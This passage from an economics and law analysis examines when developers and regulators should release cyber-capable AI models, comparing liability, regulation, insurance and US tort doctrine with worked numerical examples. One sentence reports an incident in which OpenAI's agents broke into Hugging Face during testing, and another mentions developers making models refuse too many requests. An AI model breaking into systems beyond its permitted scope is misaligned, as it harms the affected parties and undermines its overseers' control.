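Regulators are therefore most likely to be too cautious when a model has no close substitute and any damage would be easy to trace to it. Once attackers have an alternative, regulators may also be blamed for delaying release.

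### Can a regulator learn without releasing the model?

Even an unbiased regulator would have to decide how to learn about a model's dangers. Economists disagree about whether uncertainty about them is a reason to delay release.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that can spread through every sector of the economy. It may turn out to have very harmful uses (a disaster), in which case some sectors cannot go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

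In one example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology makes output grow by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if growth is 3.8%.

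A better technology can spread more slowly because its damages grow along with its abilities. In a sector where damages would be three times output, being unable to abandon the technology after an immediate disaster would cost about 193 times the sector's current annual output at the lower growth rate, and about 1,050 times at the higher one. Delaying adoption by a year also sacrifices little, because future benefits grow almost as fast as the example's 4% discount rate shrinks them. If damages are small relative to output, faster growth supports faster adoption.

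These decades do not apply to the release of a single AI model, because Acemoglu and Lensman describe the spread of a whole technology, whose value keeps growing while society waits. An individual model loses value quickly, at 10% a month in the two-date calculation.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms simply because time passes. Gans calls this "lab learning" because it requires no use outside a laboratory. In the alternative, learning by doing, people discover harm only once the technology is in use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

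A numerical version of Gans's two-period model shows how much this matters. Full release brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Under learning by doing, full release is certain to reveal any harm, and release to half the users has a 50% chance of revealing it. Under lab learning, tests have a 50% chance of revealing it. The table gives the best first-period decision.

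| How society learns | Can it withdraw the technology? | 20% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use | Yes | Release fully | Release fully |
| From use | No | Release to about 69% of users | Do not release |
| From tests | Yes | Release fully | Wait for the tests |
| From tests | No | Wait for the tests | Wait for the tests |

These results are calculated directly from the model's payoffs because some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain errors. If the chance of harm is 30% and society learns from use and can withdraw the technology, release loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 0.63. If society cannot withdraw the technology, releasing it at the same level of risk is a mistake.

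The dispute therefore depends on whether a regulator can learn enough before release. For a cyber-capable model, tests can show whether it writes working exploits, but they reveal much less about how many criminals will use it or how quickly owners of vulnerable systems will patch them. Gans similarly argues that when a technology changes how people behave, laboratory tests may detect its direct effects but miss the wider response.

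A hosted AI model comes fairly close to meeting the conditions that favor early release, because the developer can monitor its use and shut it down. But attackers keep the exploits they have already written and try to hide their activity, so a month without detected misuse is weaker evidence of safety than Gans's model implies.

The case for waiting applies to open weights because the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. Even if use is the best source of evidence, a regulator can get much of that evidence from a hosted release before allowing the developer to release the weights.

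A small release may also provide nearly as much information as a large one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a trial in which each extra user adds less information than the last. In one version of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of producing one. They propose two-stage approval on this basis, and cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of such a trial. But a trial among trusted defenders provides little evidence about misuse, because none of the users is trying to attack anyone. It provides better evidence of how many flaws the model finds and how long they take to repair.

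### Reasons to release earlier, or to the government first

The influences described so far mostly make a regulator cautious, but competition between states can have the opposite effect. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (Lian and Schaab, 2026) shows how strategic interactions between countries shape incentives to regulate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one possible mechanism, in which a government that feels threatened by an adversary's AI removes limits on its own industry.

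In the two-date calculation, a government that fears another country's developers will overtake its own is in the same position as a developer with a rival. If it puts the risk of being overtaken at 0.20 a month, its preferred wait before release also falls from 4.6 months to 1.2, while the best release date for the two countries together barely changes.

A government may also ignore harm that falls abroad. Attackers can use a model released in one country against hospitals in another, whose patients do not vote in the first. In the calculation, a government that counts the whole benefit but only half of the harm prefers immediate release.

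Competition need not lead to a race. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If each expects the other to cooperate, neither gains by hunting alone. In the preemption game, by contrast, a player does best by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Which game two governments are in depends on whether an early release brings a lasting advantage. If it brings only a few weeks' lead, mistrust may be the main obstacle to waiting.

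A government may prefer that a model be released in another country first. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, finds that firms sometimes delay to free-ride on a rival's experiment. A cautious regulator could do the same by waiting for the public in another country to discover a model's faults.

Economic growth is another common reason for releasing models quickly. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that compliance diverts Western firms' engineers and capital while their Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. The article covers rules such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts large online platforms, so it is at best indirect evidence about release dates.

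Society also benefits from growth. If release were really worth 150 instead of 100, society and a faithful regulator would both shorten the wait to about 1.9 months. The regulator prefers too early a date only if it exaggerates the growth or gives too little weight to the accompanying harm. Lobbying can cause either mistake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes AI companies promoting the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. China may still be a serious competitor, but officials have reason to check the claim when it comes from companies that want fewer rules.

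Security agencies have a further motive, since they can use a cyber-capable model themselves. Suppose the model finds a flaw in equipment that both a foreign army and domestic hospitals use. An intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret so it can spy on the army, while the hospitals need a patch. The agency would then prefer immediate access for itself and a delay for everyone else, including the defenders who would repair the flaw. The US has asked to test new models before Britain does, which could give it a period of exclusive access, whatever its reason for asking.

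Exclusive access of this kind wastes the delay. If an agency keeps the model for three months and nobody patches flaws during that time, the best possible release afterwards is worth about 28 to society instead of 37.8. A short government test that passes flaws on to the people who can repair them would avoid this loss, so the loss depends on whether the agency has to share what it finds.

The last table lists these aims separately, but a real regulator will have several at once. Its dates come from the two-date calculation, in which society prefers to wait 4.6 months.

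| What the regulator wants | Effect on the release date | Wait in the example |
|---|---|---|
| To protect consumers, ignoring the developer's profit | Later | 7 months |
| To avoid blame, counting harm twice | Later | 9.2 months |
| To meet a review deadline | Earlier, with a higher risk of error | – |
| To learn from tests before an irreversible release | Later, especially for open weights | – |
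| To learn from use of a model it can withdraw | Earlier, for hosted models | – |
| To learn from another country's release | Later | – |
| To stay ahead of another state | Earlier | 1.2 months |
| To protect its own residents, ignoring the half of the harm that falls abroad | Earlier | None |
| To raise economic growth, if the benefit is really 150 | Earlier, for society as well | 1.9 months |
| To use the model for intelligence work | Immediate for the agency, later for everyone else | Society's wait plus 3 months |

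## When does liability alone lead a developer to the right date?

Liability works best when the share of the harm a developer expects to pay for is close to its share of the benefit. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm would usually wait too long to release its model.

### Matching the share of harm to the share of benefit

In the two-date calculation, the developer's date matches society's when the developer's share of the harm, χ, equals its share of the benefit, Π/B, which is 30% in the example. The developer's profit after damages is then 30% of society's net benefit on every possible date, so both are highest on the same date.

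This condition does not depend on the initial harm, the discount rate or the speed of patching. The main attraction of liability is that a legislator who knew the developer's share of the benefit could set the right share of harm without knowing how dangerous the model was, and the developer would work out the date.

| Share of harm the developer pays for | Release date | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
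| 10% | At once | 20 |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 33.0 |
| 30% | 4.6 months | 37.8 |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 34.1 |
| 100% | 12.6 months | 24.8 |

A liability share of up to 15% has no effect on the release date, because the damages the developer would avoid by waiting are smaller than the profit it would postpone. Too little liability is worse for society than too much. Halving the right share from 30% to 15% loses society 17.8, while doubling it to 60% loses about 6. But full liability is only slightly better for society than immediate release.

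Full liability can also block a useful release permanently. Suppose nobody patches and expected harm stays at 80. Society would gain 20 from release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 50 and never release. If it paid for only 30% of the harm, it would earn 6 and release immediately, which is best for society.

Competition raises the share of the harm that the developer needs to pay for. If the risk of being overtaken raises its discount rate from 0.10 to 0.30 a month, the share that leads it to the right date rises from 30% to 50%. Stronger competition raises the share further, but never above 75% in this example, because at 75% the developer would lose money by releasing before harm had fallen to 40. This assumes that the rival's behaviour is a fixed risk. In a race like Qi's preemption game, liability would close only part of the gap between the developer's release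 date and the right one.

The condition is also awkward to put into law. Courts usually base compensation on the victim's loss, not on the defendant's share of the product's benefit. And the share of the harm that the developer should pay for is lowest for models that most benefit people who don't pay the developer, such as users of free software that a volunteer has repaired with the model. A legislator would have to explain to the victims of an attack why the developer of such a model owed them less.

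### Testing before launch and learning afterwards

The two-date calculation assumes that the developer knows how much harm to expect, but in practice it has to decide how much to spend on finding out. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies a firm whose product may be good or bad for society. Before launch, the firm pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers the estimated chance that the product is good. After launch, people learn from its use at no direct cost, but a bad product harms them while they learn.

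The firm therefore needs three thresholds. It abandons the product if the chance that the product is good falls too low during testing, launches it if that chance rises high enough, and withdraws it if later evidence is bad enough. The firm earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

Henry and colleagues represent liability as a charge for every month that a bad product stays on the market. The charge is strict, meaning the firm pays whether or not it was careless. The table below shows the solution to their equations for an illustrative case. A good product is worth 100 a month to society, including 30 in profit for the firm. A bad one brings the same benefits but also does 300 of harm a month, for a net loss to society of 200. Testing costs 10 a month, the discount rate is 10% a month, and the evidence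 is weak enough that the odds in favour of the truth take on average about 14 months to double.

| Who decides | Abandons testing below | Launches at | Withdraws at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 38% | 70% | 50% |
| Firm under full liability | 74% | 85% | 77% |
| Firm that pays for 30% of the harm | 49% | 58% | 50% |

The percentages are chances that the product is good. Under full liability, this firm bears society's whole loss from a bad product but receives only 30% of the gain from a good one, so it gives up on promising products, launches late and withdraws too readily. If it received the whole gain, its gains and losses would be the same as society's, and all three of its thresholds would be right.

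A firm that pays for 30% of the harm has a 30% stake in both the gains and the losses, so it withdraws at the same point as society would. But it still pays the full cost of testing. Tests are worth less to it than to society, so it does too few of them. Society would continue testing whether the chance that the product is good is 45% or 60%, but the firm gives up at 45% and launches at 60%.

The liability share that leads to the right release date when the danger is known leads to too early a launch when the developer has to pay to discover the danger. In the example, a subsidy for 70% of the testing cost would correct this, because the firm would then have the same stake in testing as in everything else. Henry and colleagues warn that somebody has to finance such subsidies and that firms may misstate the costs and value of their work.

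Without subsidies, liability should be lower if the product looks unpromising at the start, to encourage testing, and higher if it looks promising, to delay the launch. In either case, liability should be less than full, and the firm still abandons or launches the product too early.

A regulator could order withdrawals instead of relying on damages. If it withdraws products at the same threshold that liability would produce, the firm tests more, because it keeps its profit while a bad product is on the market. The firm also launches sooner if testing is cheap. But it has a new reason to delay, because if it launches with stronger evidence, more bad news has to arrive before the regulator withdraws the product.

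The regulator could also control the launch through an approval process, leaving the firm to decide only how long to keep testing. A firm that gets most of the benefit then tests for too long, because approval would be profitable even if the product turned out to be bad. A firm that gets little of the benefit gives up too soon. The best combination in Henry and colleagues' model therefore depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to others:

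- If others get none of it, full liability is enough.
- If they get a little, the regulator should use society's thresholds for launch and withdrawal, and partial liability should discourage the firm from testing hopeless products.
- If they get a lot, there should be no liability, and approval and withdrawal rules should both be more lenient than society's thresholds, to encourage testing.

A model that finds flaws in widely used software probably belongs in the last group, but that is a weak reason to exempt its developer from liability. The theory assumes that a competent regulator approves the product first and that withdrawing it ends the harm. If nobody can withdraw the product, as with open weights, society's threshold for launching should rise from 70% to 78% in the example. The theory also leaves out patching, so it treats delay as a way to gain information but not to make the product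 safer.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer use a different test, finding that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when the social returns to an activity exceed the expected harm from a firm taking too few precautions. In the US, regulatory approval has not always protected firms from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues describe a 2008 Supreme Court decision that shielded the makers of approved medical devices from many claims, and a 2009 decision that refused similar protection to a drug manufacturer.

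### Knowledge, lawsuits and administrative cost

So far the only limit on liability considered has been the share of harm that the law assigns to the developer. Victims may also not sue, or the developer may be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

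Suppose a homeowner cuts down a tree and it falls on a neighbour's garage. Liability works well here because the homeowner knew more about the tree than any official, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the homeowner can probably pay. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell contrasts cases like this with health risks such as asbestos, where a patient may never learn what caused the illness and the total harm may exceed the firm's assets. An attack carried out with an AI model is more like the asbestos case.

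The same paper compares the two tools in a numerical example. Each firm could cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. The firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and must require every firm to spend the same amount on precautions. Without liability, the best requirement is $86.12 per firm. The table shows the results for firms with different assets and chances of being sued.

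| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Better tool if used alone | Best requirement alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, using both tools is better than using either alone. The requirement can be lower than it would be on its own, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than it requires. In the first case, the requirement affects only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. In the last case, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the requirement, so it adds nothing.

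Applied to release dates, this argument supports a short minimum wait for all dual-use models, with liability making the developers of the most dangerous ones wait longer. The argument depends on those developers being easy enough to sue and rich enough to pay damages.

Shavell then supposes that the regulator knows something the firms do not. For example, a security agency might know that a criminal group was preparing to use the next model to attack hospitals, but be unable to tell the developer. In the version of the example with $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best requirement alongside liability is $70 if the risk is what firms expect and $81 if it is higher, and no requirement is needed if it is lower. A regulator with better information about attackers therefore has a reason to require a longer wait in some cases, even if the developer knows more about its own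 model.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check behaviour whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell (2012) finds that this also holds for negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if careless. The advantage is probably smaller for leading AI models than for cars or falling trees. Only a few companies release such models, so a regulator would have few releases to review, but one popular model could contribute to thousands of attacks, each requiring a technical investigation to establish what part the model played.

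### Developers that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000. As a result, some people take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, and people who would have taken them up anyway are less careful.

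In the two-date calculation, a developer that could pay for only 10% of the harm would release at once, however much the court awarded. A larger award would increase what the victims were owed, but the developer could not pay them any more, so it would have no more reason to wait.

The way delay reduces harm also matters. Shavell assumes that precautions make an accident less likely without making it smaller. If patching works this way, a developer whose assets cover 30% of the possible damage waits the correct 4.6 months. But patching might reduce the number of machines an attack can reach without making an attack less likely. The developer would then lose all its assets in any early attack, and waiting would save it nothing until the possible damage had fallen to an amount it could pay.

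In that case, a developer whose assets cover 30% of the initial damage releases immediately, because that is worth 6 to it, compared with 5.1 for its best later date. If its assets cover slightly more than 31%, it waits 12.6 months. No level of assets leads it to choose 4.6 months. A small change in a company's finances could therefore move a release by a year without bringing it closer to the right date.

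Judgment-proof firms can take too much care as well as too little. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) points out that money spent on precautions is no longer available to pay damages. A firm close to insolvency may therefore overspend on precautions, since some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. This applies more to buying safeguards than to delaying a release, which usually reduces future income instead of using up cash.

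#### Paying only for releasing too early

Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less serious under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability. The difference is large for release dates. Suppose a court treats any release before 4.6 months as careless and any later one as careful. If the developer waits 4.6 months, it earns 18.9 and owes nothing. If it releases immediately, it earns 30 minus the damages it expects to pay. It therefore waits if it expects to pay for more than about 14% of the harm.

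Unlike strict liability, this rule also doesn't make the developer wait too long if it can pay for all the harm. The date is the same whether the developer can pay for 14% of the harm, 100%, or any share in between. With the competing developer described above, the minimum share is about 29%, whereas strict liability requires exactly 50%.

The disadvantage of negligence is that the court needs to know the right date, whereas strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer. Victims must also prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, argues that they cannot do this when the important design and safety decisions happened inside a developer's laboratory. The objection is weaker for release dates, because the date is public and the list of early partners often is too. But a victim may still struggle to prove that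 the developer knew what the model could do.

#### Insurance and other sources of money

Insurance could provide the money a developer lacks, but a judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets would pay more for full coverage than it was worth to them, because seven-tenths of the premium would go toward damages they could not have paid themselves.

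If the law requires insurance, a firm has a reason to take precautions when the insurer can check them and adjust the premium. Otherwise, the firm may take even less care than it would without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at risk. An insurer can easily see when a developer releases a model and to whom, so insurance works better for the timing of releases than for the quality of safeguards. But if the insurance covered all the harm, premiums would have the same effect as full liability, and the developer would again wait 12.6 months. In the example, the developer should have to insure only 30% of the harm.

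A minimum asset requirement would also exclude firms that were certain to be unable to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out firms that should take part. A small developer might be willing to pay for the average harm its model causes but unable to pay for the worst attack, and a rule based on the worst attack would leave the market to large companies.

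Ordinary insurance may be unavailable for the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which transfer the risk of a rare disaster to investors. If investors charged less after more systems had been patched, the developer would have a reason to delay release. To set that lower price, investors would need a credible estimate of how much the patches had reduced the risk.

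Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make leading AI companies jointly pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds one company's means. Victims would get more money, but the company that released the model would already have paid all it could, so the proposal would not directly give it more reason to wait. Release dates would improve only if the other companies, wanting to avoid paying, could learn of a dangerous release in advance and pressure the company responsible. Competition law might restrict how they did so.

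### Unclear rules and catastrophic harm

Even a developer that victims can sue and that has plenty of money may not know what a court will require. According to Henry and colleagues, a 1990 paper by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson shows that combining liability with regulation improves welfare when it is uncertain how courts will behave. In the two-date calculation, suppose the court applies a negligence rule and is equally likely to require a wait of 3, 4.6 or 6 months. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm waits 6 months to be sure of meeting the requirement, while one that would pay for only 15% waits 3 months and risks losing in court.

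The same uncertainty therefore makes one release too late and the other too early. A legal minimum wait of 4.6 months would correct the early release. It would correct the late one only if the court also accepted the minimum as sufficient care, which would protect a developer who had waited that long from lawsuits.

Catastrophic harm is harder to handle through liability, because nobody may be able to pay for it. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products that partly operate themselves, such as self-driving cars. These products cause ordinary accidents and carry a small risk of enormous harm, for which full liability is impractical. Chen and Hua find that making a firm pay more than the harm it causes in ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even if it reduces research, because it discourages the firm from giving the product too much autonomy.

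A similar surcharge could change a release date. Suppose the expected harm of 80 consists of 8 from ordinary attacks, which the developer can pay for, and 72 from a catastrophe, for which it can pay almost nothing. If the developer pays only for the actual harm from ordinary attacks, it bears 10% of the total and releases at once. If it pays three times that amount, its share rises to 30% and it waits 4.6 months. This works if patching reduces both kinds of harm at the same rate.

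The surcharge does not directly reward work that prevents only the catastrophe, such as a safeguard against attacks on power grids that does nothing about ordinary fraud. This is the main limitation in the version of the paper published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026. Chen and Hua find that liability can lead to the right amount of research when the research reduces AI's risks in general. When firms can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, and regulating those risks may work better.

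Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes a more targeted surcharge. If an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the responsible party would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that nearly happened. For a dual-use model, the harm might be malware that shut down one clinic and nearly spread to every hospital in the country. The developer would have a reason to reduce the extreme risk, provided that near misses occur before the catastrophe and that courts can estimate how bad they could have been.

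### A checklist for a dual-use model

Liability is most likely to be enough for a hosted model from a wealthy company when investigators can trace attacks to it and no single attack could cause enormous harm. Published weights from a small developer are close to the opposite case. Before relying on liability alone, a legislator would need to check these conditions:

1. The developer expects to pay for a suitable share of the harm. This is unlikely to happen on its own. Full compensation is too much if much of the model's benefit goes to others, while untraced attacks and unpaid awards push the expected payment down. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could rely on that across models. What the law would currently make a developer pay is a separate matter.

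2. Victims can identify the model and have a reason to sue. A company that hosts a model may have records of an attacker writing an exploit with it, but the victim first has to know which company to ask. Developers of open weights have no such records. If an attack costs each of a million people $20, few of them will sue individually, even if the source is clear.

3. The developer can pay for the attacks that matter most. A large AI company could probably compensate a hospital for a week of disruption. It might not be able to pay for a long national power failure, and a small company might be unable to pay for either.

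4. The developer knows enough to choose a date. It knows the model better than outsiders do, but system owners know more about their patching and security agencies may know more about attackers. Even if everyone has the same evidence, a developer may be more optimistic than society, in which case Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges based on harm generally fail to give the right result.

5. The developer can act on bad news after release. The threat of damages gives the host of a model a continuing reason to monitor users and suspend the service if attacks increase. Once a developer has published weights, it can do little to reduce what it will owe, so liability has to have its effect before the evidence from use exists.

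6. The developer wants to release the model eventually. Higher damages cannot hurry a company that earns more by restricting access, so defenders left waiting would need a rule that gives them access.

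## How much would a developer have to pay today if its released model were misused?

Under present US law, a developer would probably pay for only a small share of the harm criminals do with its released model. For many cyberattacks it would pay nothing. The share could be large if an attack injured people and records showed the attacker had used the model. But courts have only begun to hear cases about this kind of AI, and the early ones mostly concern chatbots and suicide.

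Suppose a criminal signs up for a hosted model and uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies, and the hospital loses a week's income. The police cannot find the criminal, so the patient's family and the hospital sue the developer. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only liability for injuries that clearly applies to AI developers in the US. The family and the hospital have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their losses, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

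### A negligence claim, step by step

**Duty.** People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally have to take reasonable care, which can include taking care not to enable a crime. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard it against a thief who might kill with it. But courts make exceptions for ordinary commerce. For example, car dealers don't have to check that buyers have driving licences, although some buyers will predictably drive badly. A judge would have to decide whether releasing a dual-use model is more like storing anthrax or selling cars.

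Some people in the industry think the developer of a general model should owe nothing for its misuse. Ramakrishnan calls this view indefensible but leaves open how far a developer's duty should go. Ramakrishnan also suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims early so that fear of lawsuits does not keep useful capabilities off the market.

To decide **breach**, the jury would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. No rule sets how long such a developer would have waited to release the model. The family could argue that the company cut its tests short, used weak filters, ignored suspicious accounts, or opened the model to the public before defenders had used it to repair their systems. If a rival had given defenders early access to a similar model, the family could cite that as a precaution the company should have taken.

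In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of a teenage boy who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI moved a launch forward to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

Releasing a model at all can also be careless. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A dual-use model would rarely meet that test, because defenders benefit from it. A plaintiff would therefore have a better chance arguing that the developer released the model too early than that it should never have released it.

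Evidence that a developer was careless is usually inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that a claimant should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of breach when a model malfunctions badly, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. This would probably help the family less than it would help the victims of a model that acted on its own, because in the family's case the model did what its user asked.

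The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, but that is not a complete defence. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a criminal's act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it created the risk of that act.

It is harder to prove that the model and its early release made a difference. If the attacker could have done the same with a substitute, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. If the family argues that the developer should have waited three more months, the family must show that the delay would have prevented the death, perhaps because the hospital would have installed a patch by then. That argument is weak if the hospital patches its computers once a year, however reckless the release was.

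Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happened, a jury may find that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects claimants with strong evidence of carelessness to get similar leeway against AI developers.

Plaintiffs would still need some evidence that the attacker used this model, which is hardest to find when the weights are open. Releasing open weights, the riskier form of release, can therefore reduce what the developer expects to pay. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

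**Damages.** The family can claim for the patient's death. If the malware destroyed equipment, the hospital can claim for the equipment and the income it lost as a result. But if the malware only locked the computers for a week, the hospital's loss is probably "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. US courts rarely compensate this in negligence. In a 1931 case, a lender that relied on a careless audit could not recover its money from the accountants because it had no special relationship with them.

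Much of the harm from cybercrime, including ransoms and stolen savings, is of this kind. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to developers whose models themselves commit fraud, but rejects a general duty not to enable fraud by others, because victims could then routinely sue a programming teacher whose pupil turned out to be a thief. Even after this reform, victims would bear most of the cost of financial crimes that people commit with a model's help.

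A jury can also award punitive damages, which can exceed the victim's loss, against a developer that consciously ignored a serious danger. This makes it legally risky for a developer to have internal test results, since a plaintiff can use them to prove what the developer knew. Fines have a similar effect in Figueroa and colleagues' model.

### A rough estimate

The likely payment varies greatly between attacks.

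| Attack | Share of the harm the developer would probably pay for |
|---|---|
| People are injured, and a hosted model's logs record the attacker's work | Possibly large, if a jury finds the release careless |
| Criminals use a hosted model to steal money or lock computers | Little or none |
| An attacker may have used open weights, but nobody can prove it | None |
| A power failure lasts for weeks and costs more than the developer owns | A small part, even if the victims win |

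Suppose, for illustration, that courts compensate half of the harm, victims can identify the model in half of those cases, and half of the victims who identify it sue and win. The developer then expects to pay for about 12% of the harm from a careless release. These odds probably overstate how much victims would recover, but 12% is still less than the roughly 14% needed for a negligence rule to make the developer in the two-date calculation wait.

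The estimate leaves out legal costs and bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the reputational risk of a lawsuit deterred companies more than the money at stake did. A large developer may therefore be more cautious than its expected damages alone would make it.

A developer also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance allow, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. If a small developer loses coverage, victims collect less. A rich developer without coverage would have to pay from its own funds, which gives it more reason to be careful.

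A very large claim can also make a company less careful while the case is in court. If the company expects the judgment to bankrupt it, taking further risks adds little to what it could lose. Ramakrishnan warns that such a company might race ahead even faster in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Should victims have to prove carelessness?

Strict liability would spare the family from proving breach. US law already applies it to a few "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where debris can land somewhere unexpected even when the crew is careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because no safeguard fully removes the risk it poses to computer systems. Victims could recover full damages from either the company hosting the model or the person using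 it, and juries would not have to decide what counts as careful AI research. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the category for risks of physical harm, so they would have to stretch it to cover stolen data or money.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist applying the rule to developers. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. The more recent *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also excludes activities in common use, and models that can exploit software flaws may soon be common.

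Another objection is that full liability makes a developer too cautious when much of the benefit goes to others. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be strange to make the developer pay simply because the model taught well. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid that result, but courts would have to decide whether the ability to find software flaws is one of them.

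Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law concerns only precautions, so it cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless. The article found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

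Weil and Shavell would use subsidies to address the lost benefits and leave developers liable for all of the harm. This works for the release date. In the two-date calculation, a subsidy that raised the developer's gain on release from 30 to 100 would make it wait the right 4.6 months under full liability. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not stop the developer from making its model refuse too many requests. The developer would still save money by blocking code that an attacker might misuse, even when the person asking was probably a defender.

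Porcaro's argument is stronger for accidents during testing than for misuse after release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the model itself, so it could not argue that it had only sold a dangerous thing that someone else used.

### Is a dual-use model a defective product?

The family could also sue under product liability, which makes companies that sell or distribute a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, sometimes without proof that they were careless. In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was a product for this purpose. The ruling only let the case continue, and the company later agreed to settle. Courts disagree about whether other software is a product.

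A model that helps criminals find flaws may not be defective, because finding flaws is what defenders want it to do. If the complaint is that the developer released the model to the public too early, the fault lies in that decision, not in the model's design. Ramakrishnan worries that a jury told to compare the model with "an alternative design" would focus on the wrong question. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who supports product liability for AI, argues that claimants can use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the product framework can distort how much those choices matter.

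Product liability also applies only to products that a company sells or distributes commercially. It would not cover an attack with stolen weights and probably would not cover weights that a developer published without a commercial motive, but negligence can cover both. Ramakrishnan is still open to strict product liability for a narrow group of egregious malfunctions, where the model's behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness.

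The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) objects to making developers automatically responsible under any of these rules. In comments on draft NIST guidance about misuse, it argues that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That might be a company that built an application on the model and knows its customers, while the original developer may have little control over how others use the model.

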